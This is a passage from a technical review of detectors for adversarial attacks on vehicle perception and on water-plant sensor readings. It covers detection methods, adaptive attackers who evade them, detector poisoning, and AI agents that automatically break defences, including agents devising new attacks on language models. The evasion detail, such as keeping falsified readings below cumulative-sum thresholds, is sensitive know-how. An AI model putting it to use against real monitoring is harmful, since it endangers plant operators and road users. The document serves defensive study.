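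On a private road, the team drove towards a stop sign with a printed patch. The original network missed the sign in 78% of images between 12 and 8 metres, and in all of them between 8 and 4 metres. With AdROD, the attack succeeded in 2.5% of images over the whole approach in continuous mode and 5.8% in on-demand mode. AdROD did less well in a separate vehicle security challenge, with a wide-angle camera at 20 km/h, where it reduced the success of the stronger patch from 76% to 31% and 35%.

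The car may still stop even if the network misses the sign in a third of the images. In simulated drives, the vehicle began to brake once the network had found the sign in three images within a short time. It made every stop in either mode at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h it occasionally missed a stop in the on-demand mode, because fewer images showed the sign before the patch took effect.

The on-demand mode assumes that the car sees the sign before the patch hides it, which was true of the attacks Wu and colleagues examined. But in outdoor measurements by Wang and colleagues, RP2 worked best from far away. With such a patch, AdROD would have no track of the sign to lose, and the car might not see the sign until it has little room left to brake. The continuous mode doesn't depend on an earlier sighting, but it is too slow for many vehicles.

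Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew everything about AdROD except the random numbers. On a set of still images, this knowledge raised the attack's success rate only from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. AdROD does not defend against attacks that add false objects. Keeping faint detections might even help preserve those objects, so a car would also need one of the other checks.

### Fusion as a target

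Designers often propose sensor fusion as the remedy for attacks on a single sensor. Khan and colleagues criticise studies that demonstrate an attack for commonly recommending fusion without testing whether it would have stopped it. Most of the fusion studies in their survey falsify data from only one sensor.

Falsifying one sensor's data can be enough to defeat a check that matches camera and lidar boxes by their overlap. Suppose a real car is 20 metres ahead and an attacker shifts its lidar points back to 25 metres along the same line of sight. The lidar box projected onto the camera image shrinks to 80% of its original width and height, so it covers 64% of the camera's box. The overlap ratio of 0.64 still passes a threshold of 0.5, and the system may accept the wrong distance because the camera appears to confirm it. Khan and colleagues describe "frustum attacks", which also keep the camera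 and lidar results consistent with each other.

An attacker can also falsify the data from both sensors at once. In their survey, Khan and colleagues simulated an attack in which an infrared laser projects an image of a pedestrian into the camera while false signals add matching points to the lidar data. To do this, they pasted pictures of real pedestrians into recorded street scenes and placed a cluster of lidar points at the corresponding position. In the example they show, the perception network detected the fake pedestrian with a confidence score of 0.74 and a real car in the same scene with a score of 0.43.

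This is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The survey gives no success rate, and the researchers added the data digitally. They used PointPillars, a network that the survey elsewhere lists among methods that process only lidar points. The false points may therefore have produced the pedestrian with little or no contribution from the camera image. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that a network can mistake a false object for a real one if its data closely resembles a real object's.

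Producing such data on a road would be much harder. The attacker must have a clear line of sight from 10 to 100 metres away, know roughly how the camera and lidar are aligned, and synchronise the two signals to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h moves up to 70 centimetres in that time. The laser must also get through the camera's infrared filter without blinding the sensor.

The main argument for fusion is that an attacker must falsify several sensors consistently. An attacker may still defeat it, but the attack is harder and more likely to fail. Man and colleagues measured this effect in four simulated cases, with the version of PercepGuard that also uses speed data. In each case, the attacker knew how the detector worked and tried to evade it.

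| Sensors the attacker falsifies | Attacks that PercepGuard detected | Objects mislabelled without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.9% | 1.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% | 13.3% |
| Camera, lidar and speed sensor | 72.7% | 24.8% |

The speed sensor matters most, and an attacker has to get within a few centimetres of it. The equipment can also be expensive, which will deter a vandal more than a government. Man and colleagues estimate, by rough extrapolation, that a screen large enough to sometimes evade the basic version of PercepGuard would cost about $40,000, and a projector bright enough for daylight about $375,000.

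The argument that it is hard to fool several sensors at once is weaker for solid objects. Khan and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which specially designed objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar simultaneously. An attacker who leaves such an object on the road doesn't have to synchronise separate attacks, because all the sensors detect it at the same time.

Additional sensors can make detection worse if the attacker controls them all. The 72.7% in the last row is lower than the 86% that PercepGuard achieved without speed data, although the two figures come from different sets of scenes. Man and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to physically falsify three sensors at the same time. An intruder in the car's internal network could change all three readings without a laser or a screen, but the researchers leave that case to conventional intrusion detection.

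## Detecting false readings from a model of the plant

An attacker inside a plant's network can replace a reading with any value, and a careful attacker picks one that looks ordinary. A plant detector therefore predicts what the reading should be and compares that prediction with the reported value. The prediction can come from physical equations, statistical patterns in past readings, or a neural network trained on normal operation.

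### Balancing the water in a tank

In the tank described earlier, 3 cubic metres of water flow in each hour and 1.8 flow out, over a base of 2 square metres. The detector predicts the level as

ĥ(t) = y(t−1) + (q_in − q_out) Δt / A,

where y(t−1) is the last reported level, q_in and q_out are the measured flows, Δt is the time between readings and A is the area of the base. The residual is r(t) = y(t) − ĥ(t). With one reading a minute, the level should rise by 1 centimetre each time. A sudden false jump of several centimetres exceeds the 2-centimetre threshold from the earlier example and raises an alarm at once.

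A frozen reading is harder to catch. Suppose the attacker freezes the reading at 0.60 metres when that is the true level. A minute later the equation predicts 0.61, but the reported level is still 0.60, so the residual is 1 centimetre. The next prediction starts from the reported 0.60 again, so the residual stays at 1 centimetre, below the threshold, however high the water rises.

A cumulative-sum alarm solves this by adding up small residuals:

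S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − b).

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds τ. The constant b allows for noise. Aoudi, Iturbe and Almgren (2018), in *Truth Will Out*, choose b so that |r| − b is negative on average in normal operation, so S keeps falling back towards zero. If noise at the tank averages 0.2 centimetres, b could be 0.4 and τ could be 2. The table tracks the frozen reading, in centimetres, without the noise.

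| Minute | True level | Reported level | Predicted level | Size of residual | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 61 | 60 | 61 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 62 | 60 | 61 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 63 | 60 | 61 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 64 | 60 | 61 | 1 | 2.4 (alarm) |

The alarm comes after four readings, 16 minutes before the water reaches the 0.8 metres at which the PLC should close the valve.

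Residuals smaller than b never increase S. If the attacker reports a rise of 0.7 centimetres a minute instead of 1, the residual is 0.3 and S stays at zero. The PLC then closes the valve about 29 minutes after the attack begins, when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres and the true level is 0.89. A lower b would expose slower falsifications, but noise alone would trigger the alarm more often.

The detector could also start from the last level it trusted and calculate each new level from the flows, ignoring later level readings. The residual for a frozen reading then grows from 1 to 2 to 3 centimetres and passes the simple threshold in the third minute. But measurement errors also accumulate. An inflow meter that reads 2% too high adds 3 centimetres an hour to the predicted level, enough to cause a false alarm after 40 minutes.

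Engineers can use rules alongside the equation. For instance, the inflow must be zero when the inlet valve is closed, and the valve must not stay open above 0.8 metres. Such rules need no training, and operators can easily understand the alarms. But a reading frozen at 0.60 metres breaks neither rule, because the valve is normally open at that level while the tank fills.

### SWaT and BATADAL

Recordings of attacks on working plants are scarce, so researchers mostly test detectors on SWaT, a small water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD). It purifies about 19 litres a minute in six stages, each with its own PLC. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, recorded 51 sensors and actuators every second for 11 days. The plant ran normally for seven days, and the team carried out 36 attacks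 during the other four.

Of these attacks, 26 targeted a single point, such as one sensor or pump, and the other ten targeted several. Most resemble the tank example. In one attack, the team switched off the pump that empties the raw-water tank and held the reported level at 700 millimetres for 12 minutes to make the tank overflow. The readings took nearly two hours to settle afterwards. In another, the team raised the reported level of a different tank to 1,100 millimetres, and the PLC kept pumping water out while the true level fell below the low mark.

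SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* reports 41 attacks in the same recording. Aoudi and colleagues say five of the 41 had no physical impact, which probably explains the difference.

Taormina, Galelli and colleagues ran BATADAL, a 2017 competition to detect attacks on a simulated water network, and described it in *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (2018). The network, C-Town, was modelled on a real one and had seven tanks, 11 pumps and nine PLCs. Seven teams received hourly values for 43 variables: tank levels, pressures, flows, and the states of pumps and valves. One recording covered 365 days without attacks. Two others, one for practice and one for the test, contained seven attacks each.

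In some BATADAL attacks, the attacker also tries to conceal the attack. In one, a PLC received a false level of 0.5 metres for a tank and ran two pumps for 60 hours. The tank filled to its 6.5-metre limit and overflowed, while a second falsification hid the rise from the supervisory system. In others, the attacker replayed readings from the same hour one or two days earlier.

The winning team estimated water use throughout the network, entered the estimates into the hydraulic simulator EPANET, and compared the simulated values with the reported ones. It detected six of the seven test attacks immediately and the other within a few hours. However, the organisers had given every team the network model that generated the data, and water demand followed regular patterns. At a real utility, the roughness of old pipes and the true state of each valve are uncertain, so the simulated and reported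 values would differ more even without an attack.

The lowest-ranked team trained a classifier on labelled examples of attacks and detected only three of the seven. Taormina and colleagues caution that recordings usually contain too few attacks for this approach. Most plant detectors learn only from normal operation and treat large departures from it as suspicious.

### PASAD and the rhythm of a signal

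The tank takes 30 minutes to fill from 0.5 to 0.8 metres and, with the inlet closed, 20 minutes to drain back to 0.5. The level normally passes through 0.6 metres twice in each cycle, but twelve consecutive readings of 0.6 metres are abnormal. A statistical detector can flag them from the level readings alone, without flow meters or a balance equation.

Aoudi and colleagues developed PASAD ("process-aware stealthy attack detection") for this purpose. Before use, PASAD cuts a normal recording of N readings into overlapping windows of L readings each. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find the patterns that best describe these windows. It keeps the r strongest patterns as the columns of a matrix U and discards the rest as noise. It also computes the average window c.

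For each new reading, PASAD takes the window x of the latest L readings and computes how far it lies from the average:

D = ‖Uᵀ(x − c)‖².

PASAD raises an alarm when the score D reaches a threshold, which its designers set just above the highest score in a separate period without attacks. For one SWaT tank, they used windows of 5,000 readings, or 83 minutes, and kept ten patterns. PASAD reduces the latest window to ten numbers and compares them with ten stored ones, which a small single-board computer can do in real time.

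Discarding the noise helps detect attackers who keep their changes within it. The team tested this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. In one attack, they opened a steam valve that should have stayed closed. The monitored readings remained roughly within their normal range, but their pattern changed enough for PASAD to detect the attack. It was easier to detect attacks meant to damage equipment, which took about eight hours to bring the process to its safety limits. PASAD raised an alarm long before then.

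The team also compared PASAD with an autoregressive model, which predicts each reading as a weighted sum of earlier ones, combined with a cumulative-sum alarm. Both methods detected an attack that set the reactor's pressure reading to zero. Only PASAD detected an attack that opened a waste-gas valve slightly too far. This is a useful demonstration but weak evidence for ranking the two methods, because the comparison included only one attack of each kind.

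PASAD detected most of the attacks in a test on two SWaT sensors. To test for false alarms, the researchers also ran it on 106 days of data from a working water distribution plant in Sweden, where it raised only a few alarms. They did not investigate what caused the irregularities in the data, and they argue that whether such an alarm is false depends on whether operators want to know about abrupt changes.

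Because PASAD monitors one signal at a time, it can miss a false level reading that follows the usual pattern, even when that reading is inconsistent with the flow meter readings. A well-informed attacker might exploit this. In *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants*, Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) simulated attackers who build their own model of the process and place themselves between the plant and its controller. When PASAD was the detector, how well the attack stayed hidden depended partly on system noise and errors in the attacker's model.

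### Networks that reconstruct or forecast readings

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its input. The readings usually pass through a middle layer with fewer numbers than the input, so the network must use the relations between readings to reconstruct them. At the tank, inflow is high when the inlet valve is open and zero when it is closed, so the network can store both readings as one number. That number represents an open valve with zero inflow poorly, so the network reconstructs that combination badly.

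The detector measures the mean squared reconstruction error,

ε = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is the reported value of signal i, x̂ᵢ the reconstructed value and n the number of signals. Suppose the tank has four signals, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. An attacker reports an inflow of 0 while the valve position is 1. The autoencoder might compromise and reconstruct both as 0.5. If it reproduces the other two signals exactly, the error is (0.25 + 0.25)/4 = 0.125.

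The two errors are equally large, so they don't show whether the valve position or the inflow is false. More signals that depend on the same flow could show which one is false, but averaging over more signals also makes the average error smaller. In a network with 43 signals, the same falsification would give an average error of only 0.012.

An autoencoder that receives only the current readings would miss the frozen tank level, because a level of 0.60 metres, an open valve and the usual flows are a normal combination. Only the lack of change is suspicious. Many designs therefore process readings from several moments together. Recurrent networks, such as long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, process the values in order and keep a summary of what came before. Convolutional networks slide short filters along the recording to find local patterns. Either type can also forecast the next reading,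 and the detector uses the forecast error as the residual. One BATADAL team forecast tank levels from pump flow, pressure and the hour of the day, and detected all but one of the test attacks.

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) describes a common way to set the threshold. The designer runs the trained network on its normal training data and sets the threshold so that 99.5% of the errors fall below it. At one reading a second, the remaining 0.5% would cause 432 false alarms a day, so the detector averages the error over a window before comparing it with the threshold. Averaging smooths out brief spikes but delays the alarm.

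The same researchers measured an autoencoder's performance before trying to evade it. On BATADAL attacks that they recreated without concealment, it flagged 60% of the readings taken during an attack, with about 1% false positives. They then tried it on WADI, a water distribution test bed at SUTD. SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* lists 123 sensors and actuators and 15 attacks over two days. The autoencoder flagged 68% of attack readings on WADI, again with about 1% false positives. These detection rates are based on individual readings, so a detector can miss a third of attack readings and still detect every attack at some point.

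Other autoencoders did better on BATADAL. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) cites an earlier autoencoder with an F1 score of 0.886 and reports a higher score for its own. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of attack readings that the detector flags and the share of flagged readings that belong to an attack.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

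Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (August 2026) compared eleven detectors on SWaT in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems under Training-Time Data*. The table gives results for five of them after training on clean data.

| Detector | What it measures | F1 | Attack readings missed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction error over 30 readings | 0.88 | 20% | 140 seconds |
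| Local outlier factor | How sparse the training data is around a reading | 0.88 | 14% | 37 seconds |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error at one moment | 0.87 | 20% | 117 seconds |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Distance from the main linear patterns | 0.81 | 31% | 1.5 seconds |
| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits isolate a reading | 0.73 | 42% | 4.5 seconds |

The local outlier factor missed the fewest attack readings but, judging by its average scores, it probably also flagged roughly 1.5% of genuine readings, about ten times the share for PCA. An operator with few staff to check alarms might reasonably prefer PCA, an old linear method that trains in under two seconds.

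All these figures probably overstate the detectors' performance. Ozbek and colleagues set each threshold using recordings with labelled attacks, which a plant that has never been attacked does not have. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, they also divided the readings at random, so readings taken seconds apart could be split between the training and test data. The SWaT attackers were also not trying to evade these particular detectors.

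Researchers are also testing these methods beyond water systems. Argonne National Laboratory (2025) evaluated four kinds of detector, including an LSTM network, an autoencoder and a check for broken dependencies, on a test loop for advanced nuclear reactor equipment. The 12 attack scenarios ranged from a sensor that drifts gradually to coordinated attacks on the control system. Gradual drift is hard for the cumulative-sum alarm to detect, as the tank example showed, because each residual can stay below the allowance b.

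#### RADIANT

Many plants have or could buy a machine-learning detector that labels network traffic or readings as normal or malicious. A stealth attack disguises malicious activity so that the detector labels it normal. The usual remedy is to retrain the detector on examples of disguised attacks, but this takes substantial resources and may not help against new disguises.

*RADIANT* (Khan, Wali and Farrukh, 2025) leaves the existing detector unchanged and adds an autoencoder in front of it. The autoencoder reconstructs the incoming data, checks the result for inconsistencies and flags suspicious cases for further inspection. The reasoning is that data disguised to mislead a classifier may still not fit the patterns of normal operation.

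*A radiant future for cybersecurity* (Texas A&M Engineering, 2025) reports that this improves accuracy and keeps false alarms low. The developers still planned to test RADIANT against attackers who know how it works, and to measure detection delays with operators in real plants. The evidence so far covers attackers who try to deceive the original detector, but not those who also try to deceive the added layer.

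"Without retraining" also means only that RADIANT avoids repeated training on new attacks. An autoencoder trained on normal data will still become outdated when normal operation changes.

### Drift and retraining

Conditions at a plant gradually move away from those in the training data as pumps wear out, meters lose their calibration, operators replace equipment, and towns use more water in summer. This change is called drift. The readings are still genuine, but the detector's predictions get worse, and its false positive rate rises.

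Different models are sensitive to different changes. Suppose demand increases and the outflow from the tank rises from 1.8 to 2.4 cubic metres an hour, so the tank takes 60 minutes to fill instead of 30. The balance equation still works because it uses the measured flow. PASAD was trained on the old pattern, so it may raise an alarm in every cycle until someone retrains it.

A deteriorating outflow meter has the opposite effect. PASAD detects nothing if it monitors only the level, but the balance equation uses the meter's incorrect reading. With the settings from the earlier example, and ignoring noise, a meter that reads 25% too low causes residuals of just under 0.4 centimetres a minute and no alarms. At 30% too low, the cumulative sum passes its threshold after 41 minutes. At 50%, it does so every six minutes if S returns to zero after each alarm. The alarms are useful if they lead someone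 to repair the meter. Otherwise, operators will probably learn to ignore them, including any that an attacker causes.

Ordinary maintenance can also look like an attack. SUTD began one SWaT recording while the plant was emptying a tank, so for 30 minutes the level changed although the meters showed no flow in or out. A falsified level would produce the same contradiction. SUTD later released a version without those 30 minutes, and removed readings from unstable periods at WADI. During a long run in 2023, its staff set one WADI flow to zero because of a faulty sensor. Cleaning the data makes methods easier to compare, but a detector in a working plant must handle the readings that researchers remove.

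To retrain a detector, engineers collect recent normal readings from the historian, fit the model again and set a new threshold. Ozbek and colleagues describe such periodic updates as common practice. Raising the threshold without retraining is quicker, but it lets larger falsifications pass. If engineers retrain too soon after a change, they have little data on the new conditions. A week of readings, for example, can't show how demand varies over a year.

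Some detectors avoid this choice by updating continuously, but they then also learn from whatever an attacker feeds them. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) examines this risk. Periodic retraining carries the same risk if false readings have entered the historian.

The main test beds are little help in deciding how often to retrain. In SWaT, the attacks begin right after seven days of normal operation, which leaves no time for pumps to wear or seasons to change. BATADAL covers a full year, but with regular demand throughout. The record from the Swedish plant was unusually long for this research when Aoudi and colleagues published their results, but it covered only 106 days, less than a third of a year.

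## Attackers who know how the detector works

Most published detection rates come from attacks whose designers ignored the detector. Researchers collect inputs that fool a network, run the detector on them and count the alarms. A high count shows that the detector recognises those inputs, but it is poor evidence that the detector would catch an adaptive attacker, who tries to fool the detector as well as the network.

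Suppose a million patterns would make a network misread a certain road sign, and a detector flags 99.9% of them. A thousand still pass. An attacker who picks one of the million at random will almost certainly trigger an alarm, but one who can compute the detector's score can change a pattern in small steps, keeping each change that lowers the score, until the score falls below the threshold.

### Ten detectors, all evaded

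In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection schemes from the first seven papers on the subject and evaded all of them. Three of the schemes used a second neural network, five used statistical tests, and two blurred the image or added randomness to the network. The test images were handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

The study covered three attackers. The first didn't know that a detector existed. The second knew everything about it, including its trained parameters. The third knew the detector's type and training method but not its parameters. Even against the first attacker, six of the ten schemes did much worse than their designers had believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original papers had.

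For the fully informed attacker, they searched for an altered image x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ_D(x′)).

The first term keeps the image close to the original x. The term ℓ is large when the network gives a label other than the attacker's target, and ℓ_D is large when the detector would raise an alarm. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. The main task was to find a good ℓ_D for each scheme. If the detector was a second network, they treated "attacked" as one more label for the image to avoid. Blurring needed no extra term, because averaging neighbouring pixels amounts to adding a layer to the network.

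The table shows how far they had to alter handwritten digits, measured as the straight-line distance over all pixel values.

| Detector | Average change needed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05 |
| Blurring the image first | No increase |
| Same network with an extra label, "attacked" | 2.26 |
| Separate second network | 2.31 |
| Disagreement between randomised runs | 3.68 |
| Kernel density of the features | 3.81 |

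The two schemes trained to recognise attacked digits caught at least 98% of the unaware attacker's images but none of the informed attacker's. The kernel density score, which compares an image's features with stored examples, made evasion harder on digits but failed on photographs even against the unaware attacker. In 80% of cases, the altered photograph scored as more normal than the original.

Carlini and Wagner considered the scheme based on randomised runs the only one of the ten that was not completely broken. It switches off random parts of the network, repeats this 30 times and raises an alarm if the outputs disagree too much. The detector still caught 60% of the images in their first informed attack. They then fixed several sets of random choices and searched for an image that fooled the network under all of them, which worked 98% of the time. On photographs, the change had to be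 about five times larger than without the detector, but it was still invisible.

Keeping the parameters secret helped little. An attacker who didn't have them trained a similar model on other data, made images that evaded it, and used the same images on the real target. This worked against the randomised scheme for 90% of digits, and for 98% when the changes were 15% larger.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that designers should attack their own detectors with the strongest known method, adapted to the detector. They also asked designers to report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, test on more than one set of images, and publish their code. Seven of the ten schemes had no published code.

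### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that for changes of limited size, recognising that something is wrong with an image is closely linked in difficulty to working out what the image originally showed, although the first task seems much easier. Poor design may therefore not be the only reason the ten schemes failed.

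Let D be a network combined with a detector. For each input, D either returns a label or rejects the input. D is robust at distance ε for a genuine input x with true label y if it meets two conditions:

- D(x) = y, so D accepts the genuine input and labels it correctly.
- For every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε, D either returns y or rejects x̂.

The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. The distance d can be any metric, which means, among other things, that going directly from one point to another is never longer than going through a third.

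From D, Tramèr builds a classifier C that never rejects anything. Given a possibly altered input x̂, C works as follows:

1. Run D on x̂. If D returns a label, return that label.
2. If D rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for any input x′ that D accepts, and return D's label for x′.
3. If no such input exists, return a random label.

By the theorem, if D is robust at distance ε for x, then C gives the right label for every x̂ within ε/2 of x.

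The proof is short. If D accepts x̂, its label must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If D rejects x̂, the search always finds something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and D accepts x. The search may find a different input x′ first, but

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ is also within ε of x. Since D accepts it, its label must be y, and C returns the right answer.

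For example, a detector might be robust to changes of up to 8 levels out of 255 in each pixel value. An attacker changes the pixel values in a photograph of a 30 km/h sign by up to 4 levels, and the detector rejects the result. C then looks for any accepted image within 4 levels of the rejected one. Any image it finds differs from the original photograph by at most 8 levels, so its label must be 30. The same principle applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

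C is useless in practice because its search is too large. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can change by up to 4 levels in either direction, there are 9³⁰⁷² candidates, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Better searches exist, but for a neural network, no known efficient method is guaranteed to find an accepted image.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier labels any neighbour within ε/2 differently. Checking this exactly is just as slow, and the detector may reject more genuine inputs.

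#### What published detectors implied

The theorem lets a reader compare a detector with the best known robust classifiers, which researchers have tested much more thoroughly. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he estimated the share of images on which the detector was robust as at least

1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + ordinary error rate).

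For one detector from 2021, these errors were 20%, 19% and 5%. Subtracting them from 100% leaves an implied accuracy under attack of 56%, whereas the best known classifier at half the distance reached 10%. Feature squeezing, which compares a network's outputs before and after simplifying the image, implied at least 67% on ImageNet, compared with 54% for the best classifier. The Mahalanobis detector by Lee and colleagues implied at least 81% on CIFAR-10, compared with 59% for the best classifier.

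The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any then known, though none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. It is much more likely that the tests missed stronger attacks than that the designers made a breakthrough without noticing, since most of the papers tested only fixed attacks and other researchers later broke many of the detectors.

The comparison is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that a detector fails, because the implied classifier may use unlimited computing time, and a slow classifier might be more robust than a fast one. Tramèr doubts this, because a lack of training data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power does. Results for detectors with mathematical guarantees are consistent with his view. The best one he examined was provably robust for 37% of images at 8 levels, close to the 39% for a classifier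 at 4 levels.

### How far this applies to vehicles

The theorem doesn't cover most attacks on a car. A sticker may completely change a few pixels, so the natural limit is the size of the patch, which Tramèr notes is not a metric. Suppose one small patch covers the top left corner of an image and another covers the bottom right. A single patch that made both changes would have to cover almost the whole image, so it would be larger than the two small patches combined. This violates the triangle inequality, which the proof requires.

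Limits on pixel changes also fit roads poorly, for the reasons that Gilmer and colleagues gave. The theorem differs from practice in another way, which favours the defender. It assumes a detector that withstands every possible change within ε, whereas a car's detector needs to withstand only what someone can produce with a printer, a projector or a laser. A detector could do that well without implying any breakthrough in classification.

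However, the argument for adaptive testing doesn't depend on the theorem. An attacker who can see how a vehicle's detector works can still design a pattern with it in mind. How much this knowledge helps in the physical world has to be tested by experiment.

#### The case that physical limits protect cars

A printed pattern has to work at many distances and angles and in changing light. Fewer patterns can do this and also get past a detector, and a check that uses other sensors reduces the number further. *AD²* relies on a version of this argument for sound and radio interference. The low success rate of sign-hiding attacks on production cars also suggests that physical attacks are less reliable than digital ones.

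Man and colleagues tested the argument on PercepGuard, which checks whether an object moves as its label suggests. Their attacker used a patch to make a car pass for a person. To evade the detector, the patch also had to make the perception network draw a tall box instead of a wide one. The table gives results for the version of PercepGuard that uses only the boxes, tested on recorded drives with images of 416 by 416 pixels.

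| Patch size in pixels | Unaware attacks detected | Informed attacks detected | Objects an informed attacker mislabelled without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.9% |
| 40 × 40 | 100% | 90.3% | 7.8% |
| 60 × 60 | 100% | 85.7% | 12.6% |

Knowing how the detector works clearly helped the attacker, but mainly with large patches. From behind, the largest patch would completely cover most of the cars in these recordings. Trying to evade the detector also made the attacker less successful at causing mislabelling. With the largest patch, the informed attacker got 88% of objects mislabelled, compared with 93% for the unaware one.

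*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) presents stronger evidence that physical conditions limit attackers. Its detector looks for the parts of an object, such as a car's wheels or a person's head and limbs, and checks that they are where the tracking software places the object. It caught 99.5% of digital attacks and about 94% of physical ones when attackers didn't know about it. Attackers who knew about it could evade it digitally by making stronger changes, but the same attacks failed in the physical world. It is unclear how much stronger the changes had to be, because the paper's abstract gives a factor of 30 and its introduction gives 49.9%.

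#### The case against relying on them

In both studies, the designers of the detector also designed the informed attack, so they had less reason than an outsider to keep trying after a failure. The first attempt on the randomised scheme in 2017 shows that a failed attack can be misleading. Muller and colleagues conclude only that a physical attacker would need a more powerful way of altering the scene than earlier studies had used.

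Attack methods are also improving. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier patches often failed on unfamiliar networks and that researchers had tested them in few physical conditions. It describes patches designed against several networks at once, with some networks weighted more heavily than others during the design process, and reports that they remain effective in varied real-world conditions. These patches target perception networks, not detectors of adversarial inputs, but they weaken the argument that distance and weather will stop an attacker.

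Patch defences have generally done badly against informed attackers. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares several and finds that attackers with full knowledge can substantially bypass them. Of the defences that search for the patch, only PAD was largely unaffected. Defences were harder to bypass if they relied on properties that nearly all patches share, because a patch without those properties is also worse at fooling the network.

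Randomness also helped. DIFFender, which repairs images with a partly random image generator, was less vulnerable than NutNet. This agrees with the 2017 results and with those for AdROD, whose randomly generated networks left an informed attacker with little advantage.

The evidence supports the claim that physical limits make informed attacks on a car harder, especially if the detector uses information that a patch can't change, such as the car's own speed. Detectors should still be tested against informed attackers, because a perfect score against unaware ones, such as that of *AD²*, doesn't show whether an informed attacker could evade the detector.

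### Testing with AI agents

Adaptive tests are rare partly because an expert has to understand the detector, find a suitable ℓ_D and write the code. A computer then runs the attack. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), simple search algorithms break image defences far more effectively than a person could by hand.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do the expert's work. It includes 51 working implementations of image defences from 46 research papers. Some detect attacks, and others try to classify altered images correctly. It also includes 24 cleaner implementations from a teaching course. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to alter the images within a set limit. It breaks the defence if the defence's accuracy falls below half its original value.

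The agent worked in four steps. In the March 2025 results, the best model got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form. For 22 of them, it could also compute how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, which the search for an attack needs. A single-step attack worked on 13, and a full attack broke 11, or 21% of the 51. An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

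Many of the agents' failures had little to do with the strength of the defence. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of one software library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. A defence may therefore survive such an agent only because its code is awkward to work with.

Results improved quickly. In the version of the study published that July, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research defences, while all the agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the teaching versions. Models have become much better at programming since then, so agents can probably break more now.

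Agents can also invent attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help repeatedly modified and tested existing algorithms for attacking language models, and produced new ones that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods. The paper proposes that every new defence should, as a minimum, be tested against this kind of automated attack.

Each time developers change a vehicle detector, an agent could attack it on recorded drives or in a simulator. This would cost less than paying an expert for weeks of work, and could expose weak detectors before anyone prints an adversarial patch. But *AutoAdvExBench* covers single images with small pixel changes, so its scores don't measure how well an agent would do against a detector that combines several sensors over time. An attack that works in simulation would also need to be tested on a real car. Attackers can use the same agents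 if they obtain the detector's code or can build a close copy of the detector.

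## Evading and corrupting plant detectors

To evade a plant detector, a false reading has to agree with the readings the attacker can't change, and the attacker has to produce it before the next reading is due. An attacker who can't do this may still be able to corrupt the detector's training data.

### What limits a plant attacker

The values an attacker can change depend on which computers the attacker has entered. In their 2020 study of autoencoder detectors, Erba and colleagues start with an attacker who has taken over the supervisory system and can read and change everything. An attacker who controls only one substation and taps the traffic to the supervisory system can read everything but change only that substation's values. Without the tap, the attacker can read and change only that substation's values. Pumping stations may be kilometres from the reservoir they fill, so it is realistic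 to assume that an attacker controls only one site.

A white-box attacker can test false values on a copy of the detector, whereas the black-box attacker in the study knows only that some learned model checks the readings. Experimenting on the live detector is risky because every failed attempt may raise an alarm.

A method must also keep up with the rate at which readings arrive. The WADI test bed produces a new set every second, so a method that needs two seconds per set is too slow there. The simulated BATADAL network is sampled every 15 minutes, which leaves plenty of time.

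### Drift that a cumulative sum never detects

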